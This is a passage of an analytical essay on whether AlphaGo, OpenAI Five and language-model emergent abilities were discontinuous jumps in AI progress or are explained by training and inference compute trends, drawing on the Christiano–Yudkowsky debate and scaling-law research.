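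Christiano also concluded, by a different argument, that AlphaGo was no great break. Writing to Yudkowsky in September 2021, he put the best programs of 2012 at 4 to 5 amateur dan, and the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui about four years later at 4 to 5 stones stronger. He attributed one of those stones to extra compute during play. That leaves three or four stones in four years, no faster than earlier progress.

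Christiano's estimate of one stone matches the gain from running AlphaGo on a cluster instead of its best single machine. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing AI, puts that gain at around 200 Elo. The cluster version won 77% of its games against the single machine, which implies a gain of 210 Elo, and Christiano counted 230 Elo as one stone. His estimate does not appear to include the 709 Elo points AlphaGo gained between one GPU and eight, the range that mattered most to Brundage. Christiano therefore gives DeepMind's methods considerably more credit than Brundage does, but he finds no jump because he spreads the improvement over four years.

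Christiano added that this understates what happened, because the version that beat Fan Hui was a prototype still improving very quickly. He preferred to judge DeepMind by AlphaGo Zero, its self-taught program of October 2017, which he at first thought was five or six years ahead of schedule.

Yudkowsky objected to measuring the lead in stones. He suspected somebody had looked for a unit that made the past look smooth, and said going from 5-dan amateur to 9-dan professional in four years was an enormous leap. He also doubted that the earlier programs had really been 5 dan under ordinary conditions. Wikipedia's *Computer Go* gives that doubt some support, noting that Zen earned its 5-dan rank in 2011 in games played at 15 seconds a move, which leaves humans little time to think. If Zen was weaker in slow games, AlphaGo's lead was larger than Christiano assumed. Christiano answered that his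 chart of the earlier trend dated from 2014, before anyone could have drawn it to fit AlphaGo.

He then redid the estimate in Elo. Earlier progress had been about 200 Elo a year, and AlphaGo Zero stood about 3,200 above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, which put AlphaGo Zero 11 years ahead of the trend. He subtracted at least two years for hardware used during play, and some more because ratings based on games between related programs tend to exaggerate differences. That left seven to nine years, but his final overall guess was about ten, which is AI Impacts' threshold for a discontinuity.

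Applying the same measure to each version of the program shows when the lead emerged. These figures are not adjusted for compute. TPUs are Google's own chips for running neural networks.

| Version | Date | Hardware during play | Elo | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 | 2 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 | 5 |
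| AlphaGo Master | May 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 | 9 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 | 11 |

Most of the lead came after the matches that made AlphaGo famous. The victory over Fan Hui, which alarmed Yudkowsky, came only about two years early by this measure.

AlphaGo's later versions are less far ahead of the trend when their strength is measured in stones instead of Elo. DeepMind said that AlphaGo Lee could give AlphaGo Fan three stones, and that AlphaGo Master was three stones stronger than Lee. Adding those six stones to Christiano's original four or five puts Master 10 or 11 stones above the best program of 2012. That is five to six years ahead of a trend of one stone a year, rather than nine. The Elo gain from Lee to Master was 1,119 points, which is nearly five stones at Christiano's rate, rather than DeepMind's three. Either a stone is worth more Elo at the top, as Yudkowsky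 suspected, or DeepMind's ratings are inflated, as Christiano suspected.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who joined the same debate, bet on AlphaGo to beat Lee Sedol. In the transcript *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, he agrees with Christiano about the earlier Go trend and about how enormously DeepMind had increased spending on Go software. That analysis was a large part of why he made the bet, but he also extrapolated from AlphaGo's earlier win over Fan Hui and from how DeepMind seemed to choose when to play. Forecasters on Good Judgment Open also favored AlphaGo, giving it a 65% chance on the eve of the match. A bet made in advance is better evidence than an explanation afterwards, but neither Shulman's bet nor the forecast shows that anyone could have predicted the win over Fan Hui.

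### The cost of training

The hardware adjustments so far have covered only the machines AlphaGo used during games, but much of its strength came from work done beforehand. According to DeepMind's abstract, the neural networks with no lookahead played at the level of the best tree-search programs, which simulated thousands of random games. Brundage writes that AlphaGo without its tree search outperformed every existing program, but the abstract claims only that they were equal. Even matching those programs without running simulations would probably look like a huge gain in efficiency if only inference compute were counted.

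Training this ability took a lot of computation. Lee and colleagues add up the published figures: three weeks on 50 GPUs for the network that imitated human experts, one day for a version that improved through self-play, and a week for the value network. They estimate that generating the self-play games took much longer than training the networks. DeepMind simulated 100 games from each of 30 million positions, and at about 200 moves per game, that required about 600 billion moves. A team with four GPUs would have needed about a year to train the networks and more than six and a half years to generate the games, even if every setting had been right the first time.

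No earlier Go team had worked at anything like this scale. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected training compute figures for more than 100 notable AI systems. They found that a separate group of very large projects began with AlphaGo in late 2015 and used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the ordinary trend. They chose the members of this group by judgment and acknowledge that other readings of the data are possible.

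For the first AlphaGo, the formula with separate slopes for training and search cannot also remove the effect of training compute. *Learning to Play* describes Fuego, Pachi and Zen as conventional search programs with no neural network and no self-play. Programmers had used expert games to teach some programs of that period to recognize move patterns, but there was no large training process that a richer team could have scaled up. Because the old method has no training curve, nobody can say how many of AlphaGo's points it would have gained from a bigger training budget.

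A better comparison would be with other early neural networks for Go. In December 2014, Clark and Storkey published a network that predicted experts' moves 41 to 44% of the time. Ten days later, DeepMind released one that reached 55%. Two teams had therefore independently published the main idea ten months before AlphaGo played Fan Hui. The value network and large-scale self-play came later. It is an open question how much each contributed compared with what Clark and Storkey's network could have done with the same budget.

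### AlphaGo Zero: less compute to play, more to train

DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go but no human games, and had it play against itself for 40 days. It passed AlphaGo Lee after three days, matched AlphaGo Master after 21, and then beat Master 89 games to 11. Brundage had wondered how much the first AlphaGo's strength depended on human games, and AlphaGo Zero showed that a program could play better without them.

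AlphaGo Zero was 1,446 Elo stronger than AlphaGo Lee even though it played on 4 TPUs and AlphaGo Lee had used 48. Adjusting for inference compute therefore makes the improvement larger. If AlphaGo Lee lost 54 Elo each time its hardware halved, as tests on the earlier version suggest, it would have been about 190 points weaker on 4 TPUs, and AlphaGo Zero's lead at equal hardware would be around 1,640 points. This calculation assumes that the chips were identical and that the loss per halving stayed the same, but no plausible correction to these assumptions would make playing hardware the source of the gain.

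Adjusting for training compute has the opposite effect. Training AlphaGo Zero took about 3×10^23 FLOP. In Sevilla and colleagues' data, AlphaGo Master used 22 times as much training compute as any earlier system, and AlphaGo Zero used about twice as much as Master. AlphaGo Zero therefore used at least 44 times as much as AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat Fan Hui, or five and a half doublings. Nobody has published a training curve for AlphaGo Fan, but if Go scaled like Hex, where Jones measured about 150 Elo per doubling, the extra training compute would explain at least 800 of the 2,041 Elo points between the two programs. Because 44 is a minimum, the true share could be much higher.

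The adjustment for training hardware deserves more weight here than the one for playing hardware. The programs needed so little hardware to play because DeepMind had used so much to train them.

Counting training compute still leaves a jump in the record, though, because compute jumped too. Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute across the field doubled roughly every six months, a pace at which a 22-fold increase should take more than two years. Their trend for record-setting systems fit much better without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* excludes both as outliers from its trend in the largest training runs, calling them untypical of modern machine learning.

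Other developers took years to catch up. In the same data, AlphaGo Zero remained the largest training run until August 2021. An earlier analysis, which Sevilla and colleagues cite, put OpenAI's GPT-3 ahead in 2020, but only by a factor of 1.5. The two programs also made the trend look steeper in early estimates. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* calculated a 300,000-fold rise in training compute between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, which was an outlier.

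Even with a perfect scaling curve, predicting AlphaGo Zero would have required a forecast of DeepMind's budget, as with program E in the invented example.

### The experiment that would settle more

The record suggests that AlphaGo's early matches were a fairly modest advance on the trend. The win over Fan Hui put Go programs zero to about two years ahead of the long-run trend, or perhaps five years ahead if the flat years are the baseline. All of these figures are below ten years, even before any adjustment for hardware. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are more plausible discontinuities, and only their training compute could explain away much of the jump. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) also dates superhuman play to 2017, more than 30 years after programs overtook human beginners.

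To test how much AlphaGo's hardware mattered, Brundage proposed running Crazy Stone or Zen19X on a cluster like DeepMind's. Two games from 2008 can partly substitute for that test. According to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*, MoGo ran on an 800-node supercomputer and beat an 8-dan professional with a nine-stone handicap. Crazy Stone ran on an eight-core personal computer and beat a 4-dan professional with an eight-stone handicap. On computer-go.info's scale, the two results differ by only a third of a stone, but they are single games by different programs.

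The other substitute holds the program fixed. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) cites results for Pachi, which ranked 2 dan on a six-core computer and 3 to 4 dan on a cluster of 64 machines. The cluster could simulate about 200 times as many games, so nearly eight doublings added one or two ranks, or roughly 30 to 60 Elo per doubling. At that rate, moving Crazy Stone from 36 CPUs to 1,920 would raise its Elo rating from about 1,900 to between 2,070 and 2,240. That is about as strong as AlphaGo with one graphics card, and some 500 points weaker than AlphaGo with two.

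Brundage's experiment would therefore probably show that playing hardware explains only a small part of AlphaGo's lead. It would not measure the effect of training, which would require someone to take a neural network from before AlphaGo, such as Clark and Storkey's, enlarge it to suit DeepMind's budget, train it with the same compute and games as AlphaGo, and enter it in the same tournament.

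## How much of OpenAI Five's strength came from scale?

In April 2019 OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, beat the game's world champions two games to none. OpenAI credited the result to scale, because it had trained the program with a known learning algorithm and far more compute than before. A second training run later that year produced a stronger player with a fifth of the compute, which makes it harder to tell how much of the program's strength came from scale.

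Dota 2 is a game for two teams of five. Each player controls a character called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy's base. Players see only the parts of the map near their own team. OpenAI Five made about 20,000 decisions in a typical 45-minute game, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go. It played a restricted version, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without a few items that let one player control several units. Hand-written rules decided which items to buy. OpenAI let the public play against the program for four days. The program won 99.4% of 7,257 games, although people abandoned 3,140 of the games it won.

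*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained the program with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an existing reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a network in small steps toward actions that earned more reward than expected. The program played 80% of its practice games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. The developers rewarded it for winning and for intermediate achievements, such as collecting resources, which they chose using their knowledge of the game.

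Training lasted from June 2018 to April 2019. During that time, the game's publisher kept changing the rules and the developers kept changing the network. To avoid starting again, the developers used a technique they called surgery. When they added a new input, for example, they set its connections to zero, so the altered network at first played exactly as the old one had. They performed surgery more than twenty times.

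### Skill plotted against compute

By the day of the match, OpenAI Five had used about 770 (±50) petaflop/s-days of training compute. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, so the total is about 6.7×10^22 FLOP, less than a quarter of AlphaGo Zero's. That figure covers only the GPUs that updated the network, which accounted for roughly 30% of the cost. A similar number of GPUs chose the moves in practice games, and a large pool of CPUs ran the game.

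Berner and colleagues measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo. Random play scores 0, and a gap of 8.3 points means the stronger side wins about 80% of games. A hand-written bot that could beat beginners but not amateurs scored about 105, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat the champions scored 254. As training compute increased, OpenAI Five's rating rose quickly to about 200 and then more slowly, with no jump.

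The curve bends at around 600 petaflop/s-days, but probably not because of compute. At about that point, the developers gave the program control of a new action and moved to a major new version of the game. They also rated every earlier snapshot under the final rules, which put the older snapshots at a disadvantage.

In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023), Hilton, Tang and Schulman trained networks of many sizes on a one-against-one version of Dota 2, keeping the method fixed. The best rating at each compute budget roughly followed a smooth curve, except at the highest ratings, where the networks may have been approaching a ceiling. This is better evidence of smooth returns to compute than OpenAI Five's main run, though for a simpler game.

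### What larger batches bought

A training algorithm estimates how to improve the network by averaging over a batch of observations. Bigger batches give more accurate estimates, so training takes fewer steps, but each step uses more data and more compute. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived a simple approximation of the trade-off. If B is the batch size and B_crit is a constant for a given task and skill level, then:

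steps needed = minimum steps × (1 + B_crit/B)

data needed = minimum data × (1 + B/B_crit)

Doubling the batch size nearly halves the number of training steps with little extra compute when the batch is well below B_crit, but mostly wastes the extra data when it is well above. McCandlish and colleagues found that B_crit is larger for harder tasks and grows during training, which is why batches of millions of observations could be useful in Dota 2.

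Berner and colleagues tested this early in training. Increasing the batch eightfold, from 123,000 observations to 983,000, cut the number of steps needed to reach a rating of 175 by a factor of 2.5, so training to that rating took about 3.2 times as much compute. The formula then gives a B_crit of about 270,000, which means the larger batch used nearly five times the minimum data. Berner and colleagues suspected that large batches become more efficient later in training, but they did not test it. At least in the early stages, some of OpenAI Five's compute sped up training rather than making the program a stronger player.

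Compute also helped much less when the data was poor. Training slowed markedly if the practice games came from a version of the network only about eight updates old, a delay of a few minutes in a run lasting months. Using each observation two or three times instead of once could halve the speed of learning. A FLOP count does not reflect how old the data was or how often it was reused. OpenAI (2019) had expected to need sophisticated new algorithms and found that it needed scale, but also reported that achieving and using that scale took most of its research effort.

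### Why the case differs from Go

Christiano could estimate how far AlphaGo was ahead of schedule because Go programs had been improving for decades. Dota 2 had almost no comparable history. The hand-written bot is a single data point, and OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes a program for the one-against-one game. That program went from barely matching a high-ranked player to beating top professionals within a month, which shows how fast one project can improve but doesn't establish a long-run trend.

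Nobody can say how many years of progress OpenAI Five represented, because there was no trend from older methods to compare it with. The skill curve follows one program through one training run, so it shows only that more training brought steady improvement. Personal surprise is a weak substitute for a trend. In the LessWrong discussion *OpenAI releases functional Dota 5v5 bot*, a strong amateur player found the 2018 version far more surprising than a computer beating humans at Go, but noted that its restrictions removed much of the long-term planning.

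In August 2018, an earlier version of OpenAI Five lost both its games at The International, Dota 2's main annual tournament. OpenAI attributed the later version's improvement from losing to winning to eight times more training compute, and reported that it beat the earlier version 99.9% of the time. That win rate implies a gap of 1,200 Elo points, or 400 per doubling of compute, far above the 150 that Jones found in Hex.

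Extra compute may help more in Dota 2 than in Hex, but this comparison cannot show that. OpenAI noted that the test used the current rules, which favored the newer version. The developers had also changed the program, so the two versions differed in more than training compute. Within days of the tournament, they enlarged the network from 44 million to 157 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and over the following months they added inputs and changed settings.

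### Rerun

After the championship, Berner and colleagues trained a new network from scratch, using the final version of the game, the final network design and simplified settings based on what they had learned. This run, called Rerun, took two months and about 150 petaflop/s-days. The new network won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving when they stopped training it.

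| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Real time | 10 months | 2 months |
| Training compute (petaflop/s-days) | 770 | 150 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 6.7×10^22 | 1.3×10^22 |
| Result | beat the world champions | beat OpenAI Five in over 98% of games |

Rerun used the same algorithm as OpenAI Five, so the fivefold saving in compute did not come from a new way of learning. OpenAI Five had spent its first two months with a smaller network, adapted repeatedly to new rules, and been used to test settings that the developers later dropped. Surgery also seems to have done lasting damage, because the original run leveled off at a lower skill level than Rerun reached.

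Rerun also weakens OpenAI's explanation for the improvement after August 2018. If the April version had used eight times as much compute as the losing one, the losing one had used about 100 petaflop/s-days. Rerun overtook the April version with only about 1.5 times that amount. A team that already had the final setup could therefore get most of the improvement with far less than eight times the compute. Scale still explains a lot, since 150 petaflop/s-days was a very large training run for 2019 and PPO needed no fundamental change, but it explains less of the improvement over those eight months than OpenAI suggested.

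Training settings could affect results even within Rerun, whose hardware stayed the same throughout. Its rating rose from 232 to 245 while its total compute nearly doubled. The developers then cut the bonus for trying random actions to a tenth of its previous value, and the rating rose another 13 points with only about 25% more compute. A snapshot from the middle of a long run can therefore understate what a shorter run could achieve if tuned for that length.

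The right compute figure depends on the question. For placing the method on a scaling curve, 150 petaflop/s-days is much better than 770, though still slightly high because Rerun ended up well ahead of its target. As an estimate of what it took to get there first, 770 is too low because it leaves out failed experiments and everything before the last restart, and covers less than a third of the hardware cost. Rerun could use less compute only because its developers had already learned from the first run what to build.

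### How much cheaper do later versions get?

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) looks for the same pattern elsewhere by comparing the training compute that earlier and later systems used to reach a fixed level of performance.

| Earlier system | Later system | Task | Reduction in compute | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | EfficientNet | Image recognition | 44-fold | 7 years |
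| ResNet | EfficientNet | Image recognition, higher accuracy | 10-fold | 4 years |
| Seq2Seq | Transformer | Translation | 61-fold | 3 years |
| AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | Go | 8-fold | 1 year |
| OpenAI Five | Rerun | Dota 2 | 5-fold | 2 months |

The image recognition result is the most carefully measured. Hernandez and Brown retrained the networks themselves and recorded when each matched AlexNet's accuracy of 79.1%, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's first five guesses. The compute required fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. But AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30-fold. One newer network, VGG-11, eventually became more accurate than AlexNet but used 38% more compute to reach AlexNet's level.

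The Go figure is much rougher. Hernandez and Brown started from an estimate that AlphaZero's full training run used 4.4 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero's. AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps, which raises the factor to about eight. The compute estimates come from OpenAI, which aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three. DeepMind trained a three-day and a 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero, and Hernandez and Brown do not specify which one AlphaZero matched. According to *Learning to Play*, the two methods differ only slightly. For example, AlphaZero updated its network continuously, while AlphaGo Zero accepted a new network only if it won 55% of games against the old one.

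OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* compares the "tick-tock" cycle in chipmaking to a pattern in AI, where a new ability first takes a large amount of compute and refinements then greatly reduce the amount needed. A team trying to do something for the first time wants it to work, and has little reason to find the smallest amount of compute that would suffice.

An analyst who uses the compute of a first demonstration will therefore tend to undervalue its method. If the figure for the new system's compute is five times too high, an analyst using the formula for the unexplained part of a jump will credit hardware with an extra 2.3 doublings. At Jones's rate for Hex, those doublings are worth about 350 Elo points, which the analyst would wrongly attribute to hardware instead of method.

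The error reverses when the first demonstration is the older system in the comparison. Someone who compared a future Dota program with OpenAI Five's 770 petaflop/s-days would credit the new method with a fivefold gain that Rerun had already achieved. If both systems were equally wasteful, the errors would cancel. The correction therefore matters most when a wasteful first attempt, such as AlphaGo, follows a method that programmers have refined for years.

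Only some of the reductions in the table justify such a correction, though. Rerun shows how much compute the same algorithm needed once its developers knew how to train it. The transformer and EfficientNet were new designs that nobody could have used to reduce the original systems' compute at the time, so their reductions reflect later progress in methods rather than waste in the original training.

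Hernandez and Brown also think their figures leave out the largest gains, which come before a system first succeeds. They guess that DQN, DeepMind's early Atari program, could easily have needed 1,000 times more compute than AlphaGo to reach the same strength in Go. Nobody has run that experiment, so the number is only an illustration.

### A later test in Go

The best later test comes from Go. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) compared a program called KataGo with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero. ELF had used 2,000 graphics processors for about two weeks, or 74 processor-years. KataGo used fewer than 30 of the same processors for 19 days, or 1.4 processor-years, a roughly 50-fold reduction. It won 60% of a 400-game match in which both programs searched the same number of positions.

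Wu then removed KataGo's improvements one at a time and measured how much longer training took. One improvement was to search most moves briefly and only a random quarter deeply, which produced more finished games to learn from. Another was to have the network predict who would own each point on the board, so that a lost game gave information about where the mistake was. Each of the six groups of changes Wu tested sped up training by a factor of 1.25 to 1.65, and together they sped it up about ninefold. Wu suspects that several would have helped more in longer runs, and attributes some of the remaining gap to differences in engineering.

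KataGo confirms that early systems of this kind used far more compute than their results required, but much of its saving came from new ideas. ELF was a second attempt that largely followed the published method, and it still used a great deal of compute, so repetition alone does not guarantee a saving like Rerun's. KataGo's improvements also may not carry over to other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) notes that chess and Go may need compute divided differently between finishing games and searching positions.

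KataGo's developers also used their efficiency gains to train a stronger player rather than to save compute. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, by 2022 KataGo's latest networks had taken more than 15,000 processor-days to train, about 30 times as many as the original run.

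## Do language model breakthroughs follow from training compute?

Language models are a better test than Go or Dota 2 of what compute can explain, because developers train the same design at many sizes and measure each one. OpenAI built GPT-2 (2019), GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023) mainly by training transformers to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. Each model could do things its predecessor could not, and each took far more compute to train.

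### The scaling law for loss

A language model gives every possible next token a probability at each point in a text. Its loss at that point is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Its pretraining loss is the average of these losses over a large sample of unseen text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 25% would have a loss of 1.39, and at 50% the loss would be 0.69.

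Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They found that loss falls as a power of training compute:

L = (C0/C)^0.050

L is the loss, C is the training compute, and C0 is a constant that depends on the vocabulary and on how the developers divide text into tokens. The formula assumes they have plenty of text and choose the best model size for the compute they have. Each doubling of compute then lowers the loss by about 3.4%, and each tenfold increase by 11%.

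That law appeared in January 2020. Four months later, OpenAI described GPT-3. It has 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, and took about 3×10^23 FLOP to train. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) plotted its loss alongside that of smaller models, some with as few as 100,000 parameters. The power law continued for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with only a slight departure, if any.

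Comparing GPT-3 with GPT-2 is close to the ideal test, which is to run the old method at the new system's scale. GPT-3 had the same design as GPT-2, except that some of its layers used only part of the preceding text. Its training data added a large filtered web crawl to the kind of pages GPT-2 was trained on. GPT-3's loss was roughly what a forecaster would have expected from the earlier curve and the new compute budget.

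The agreement is less precise than it looks because the exponent is small. If L falls as C^−0.050, a model with a loss 5% below the curve is as good as one on the curve with 2.8 times the compute. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a network's shape hardly matters, partly because a network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a GPT-2 design with 48 narrower ones. Under their scaling law, closing that 3% gap would take 1.8 times the compute. A new method could therefore double a model's efficiency and barely move its point on the chart.

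The curve also describes one way of using compute, not the best way. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any extra compute for larger models and relatively little for more text. GPT-3 was accordingly trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind argued that this was far too little text, and researchers now treat about 20 tokens per parameter as the best ratio. GPT-3 therefore matched the curve for a method that soon proved inefficient, and some later gains over GPT-3 came from training on more text per parameter.

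### Jumps that remain on a compute axis

Many of GPT-3's test scores improved about as smoothly as its loss. Brown and colleagues averaged scores across 42 tests and found steady improvement with model size, and scores on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, rose very smoothly. Arithmetic improved more abruptly. Small models could hardly add three-digit numbers, but larger ones could.

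*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of such cases. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted it. In the paper's charts, performance stays near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs well above it.

| Ability | First model to show it | Training compute (FLOP) |
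|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3×10^22 |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1×10^23 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1×10^23 |
| Solving math word problems better by writing out the steps | LaMDA, 68 billion | 1.3×10^23 |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5×10^24 |

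Wei and colleagues put training compute on the horizontal axis. Their charts are already adjusted for compute, and the jumps are still there.

Some of the abruptness comes from having few models to plot. The two largest versions of GPT-3 differ 13-fold in compute, with no version in between, so a fairly gradual improvement over that range would look like a single step.

These jumps were hard to foresee, as the last row of the table shows. GPT-3 did no better than chance at comparing word meanings, and Brown and colleagues suspected the cause was its design, which reads text in one direction only. They suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM kept the one-way design and also failed when trained with about 3×10^23 FLOP, but succeeded with about eight times as much. In this case, more compute was enough without a change in design.

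### All-or-nothing scoring

A sudden rise in a test score does not require a sudden change in the model. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, the test gives credit only if all ten are right, and errors at different steps are independent. A model that gets each step right with probability p then solves the whole problem with probability p^10. In this invented example, each model uses ten times as much compute as the one before:

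| Training compute (FLOP) | Accuracy per step | Average steps right out of ten | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 10^21 | 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 10^22 | 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 10^23 | 97% | 9.7 | 74% |

Accuracy per step improves by less and less, while the score for whole answers rises sharply. The smallest model would also seem to have no ability, because it solves about one problem in a thousand and would usually score zero on a test of 200 problems.

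Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that scoring of this kind produced many of the reported jumps. They tested models from the GPT-3 family on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Accuracy on whole answers jumped as the models got larger. When they instead counted how many digits would have to change to make each answer right, the same outputs improved smoothly. Using more test problems, they also found that even the smallest models got whole answers right more often than chance.

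Multiple-choice tests can also make gradual improvement look sudden. If a model raises the probability of the right answer from 45% to 55% on a question with two options, its score goes from zero to one. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities, and the jumps they had examined disappeared.

Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at emergent abilities that Wei had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. More than 92% appeared under one of two scoring rules, an exact match with the right answer or a multiple-choice mark. This is weaker evidence than the rescoring experiments, because those rules may be the most common ones. They showed the effect of scoring most clearly by training small image networks, which improved smoothly but seemed to acquire an ability suddenly when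 scored on whether they classified several images in a row correctly.

Whole benchmarks can exaggerate changes too. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI derives from many tests. They assume that a model's score on each test follows an S-shaped curve as its overall capability rises:

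score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(M − D)))

M is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a sets the curve's steepness. With a = 1, an extra unit of capability might raise a score from 5% to 12% on a very hard test, but from 38% to 62% on one near the model's level. The same improvement would look like slow progress on the first test and a breakthrough on the second. But the S-curve is partly an assumption, and a different curve would change how large each model's improvement appears.

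### What changing the score does not explain

Plotting scores against compute removes jumps caused by a sudden increase in training compute, while giving partial credit removes jumps caused by the scoring rule. In the ten-step example, the score for whole answers leaps even though the models are evenly spaced in compute. If one company went from the smallest of those models to the largest within a year, even the average number of correct steps would jump from 5 to 9.7 on a chart by date.

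A smoother score does not always remove a sudden jump in performance. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested models at many points during training on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese. They measured accuracy, the probability of the correct answer, and the Brier score. All three began to improve only after pretraining loss fell below a certain level. This counts against the view that scoring explains every jump, because two of the three measures give partial credit. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists other tasks that still show jumps, including transliteration from the phonetic alphabet and arithmetic in which numbers wrap around as on a clock.

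Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the scoring argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models were already giving higher probabilities to the right answers while their scores stayed near chance. They noted that this did not let them predict when the scores would start to rise. Evidence of hidden progress is much less useful without knowing how much of it a model needs before its scores improve.

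Another objection, a practical one, is that someone who asks a model to add up a bill needs every digit to be right, so the all-or-nothing score measures what that person cares about. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues similarly that the dispute is partly over what counts as mastering a task. Yudkowsky's complaint about a shell game applies to replacing that score with a smoother one. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best score depends on what people want from a model, and they do not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Their result is most useful to forecasters, who can look for progress in small models before it shows up as fully correct answers.

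### Can anyone predict the jumps?

Researchers have since learned to predict some task scores, though mostly for models that share a training recipe. OpenAI forecast the performance of GPT-4, a frontier model, on a set of programming problems called HumanEval from training runs that used up to 1,000 times less compute. It predicted the average logarithm of the success rate, which is smoother than the success rate itself, and noted that performance on individual problems could still get worse as models grew.

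Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tried to predict accuracy directly from compute. They ran 130 training experiments at Apple, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and fitted a simple formula to each of twelve tests:

−ln(Q) = A/C^α

Q is the share of questions a model gets right, corrected for guessing on multiple-choice tests, and A and α are constants for each test. If every tenfold increase in compute halved −ln(Q), accuracy would rise from 1% to 10%, 32%, 56% and then 75%. Accuracy rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off, although the formula has no break in it.

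Schaeffer and colleagues' argument leads to the same formula. If the loss on each step follows a power law, and a model has to get every step right, then −ln(Q) is the loss per step multiplied by the number of steps, which is also a power law. Krajewski and colleagues chose their formula because it fit the data, so the match gives some independent support to the idea that sharp rises in scores come from smooth improvement.

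They then used runs of up to 6×10^21 FLOP to predict the accuracy of runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error was about 2 percentage points, but 5.6 points on grade-school math problems. Predicting accuracy directly worked better than predicting loss first and then converting it to accuracy, because the errors from the two steps add up.

These forecasts do not solve the problem that Wei and colleagues raised. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than five points above chance because those results were too noisy. Their method therefore predicts how a score will rise once it has started, but not when it will start. Their longest forecast also covers only about half the distance between GPT-3's two largest versions, measured in multiples of compute.

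Measuring very small success rates may help predict when a breakthrough begins. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, a method in which researchers let a model keep trying until it succeeds. This lets them measure success rates far too low for an ordinary test to detect, and predict the success rates of larger models from small ones.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), however, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier experiment in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores jumped, fell, changed direction, varied erratically or showed no trend. Scores on the same task could also follow different patterns in two experiments. On a test of common sense, they improved smoothly in one set of models but not in another, even though both teams had trained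 on some of the same text.

Sudden jumps were only one of five irregular patterns, so the 39% does not mean that the other 61% of abilities appear suddenly. Some of the irregularity may come from testing too narrow a range of models. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, scores showed no trend in an experiment where the models had similar losses, but a clearer trend in one where the losses varied more.

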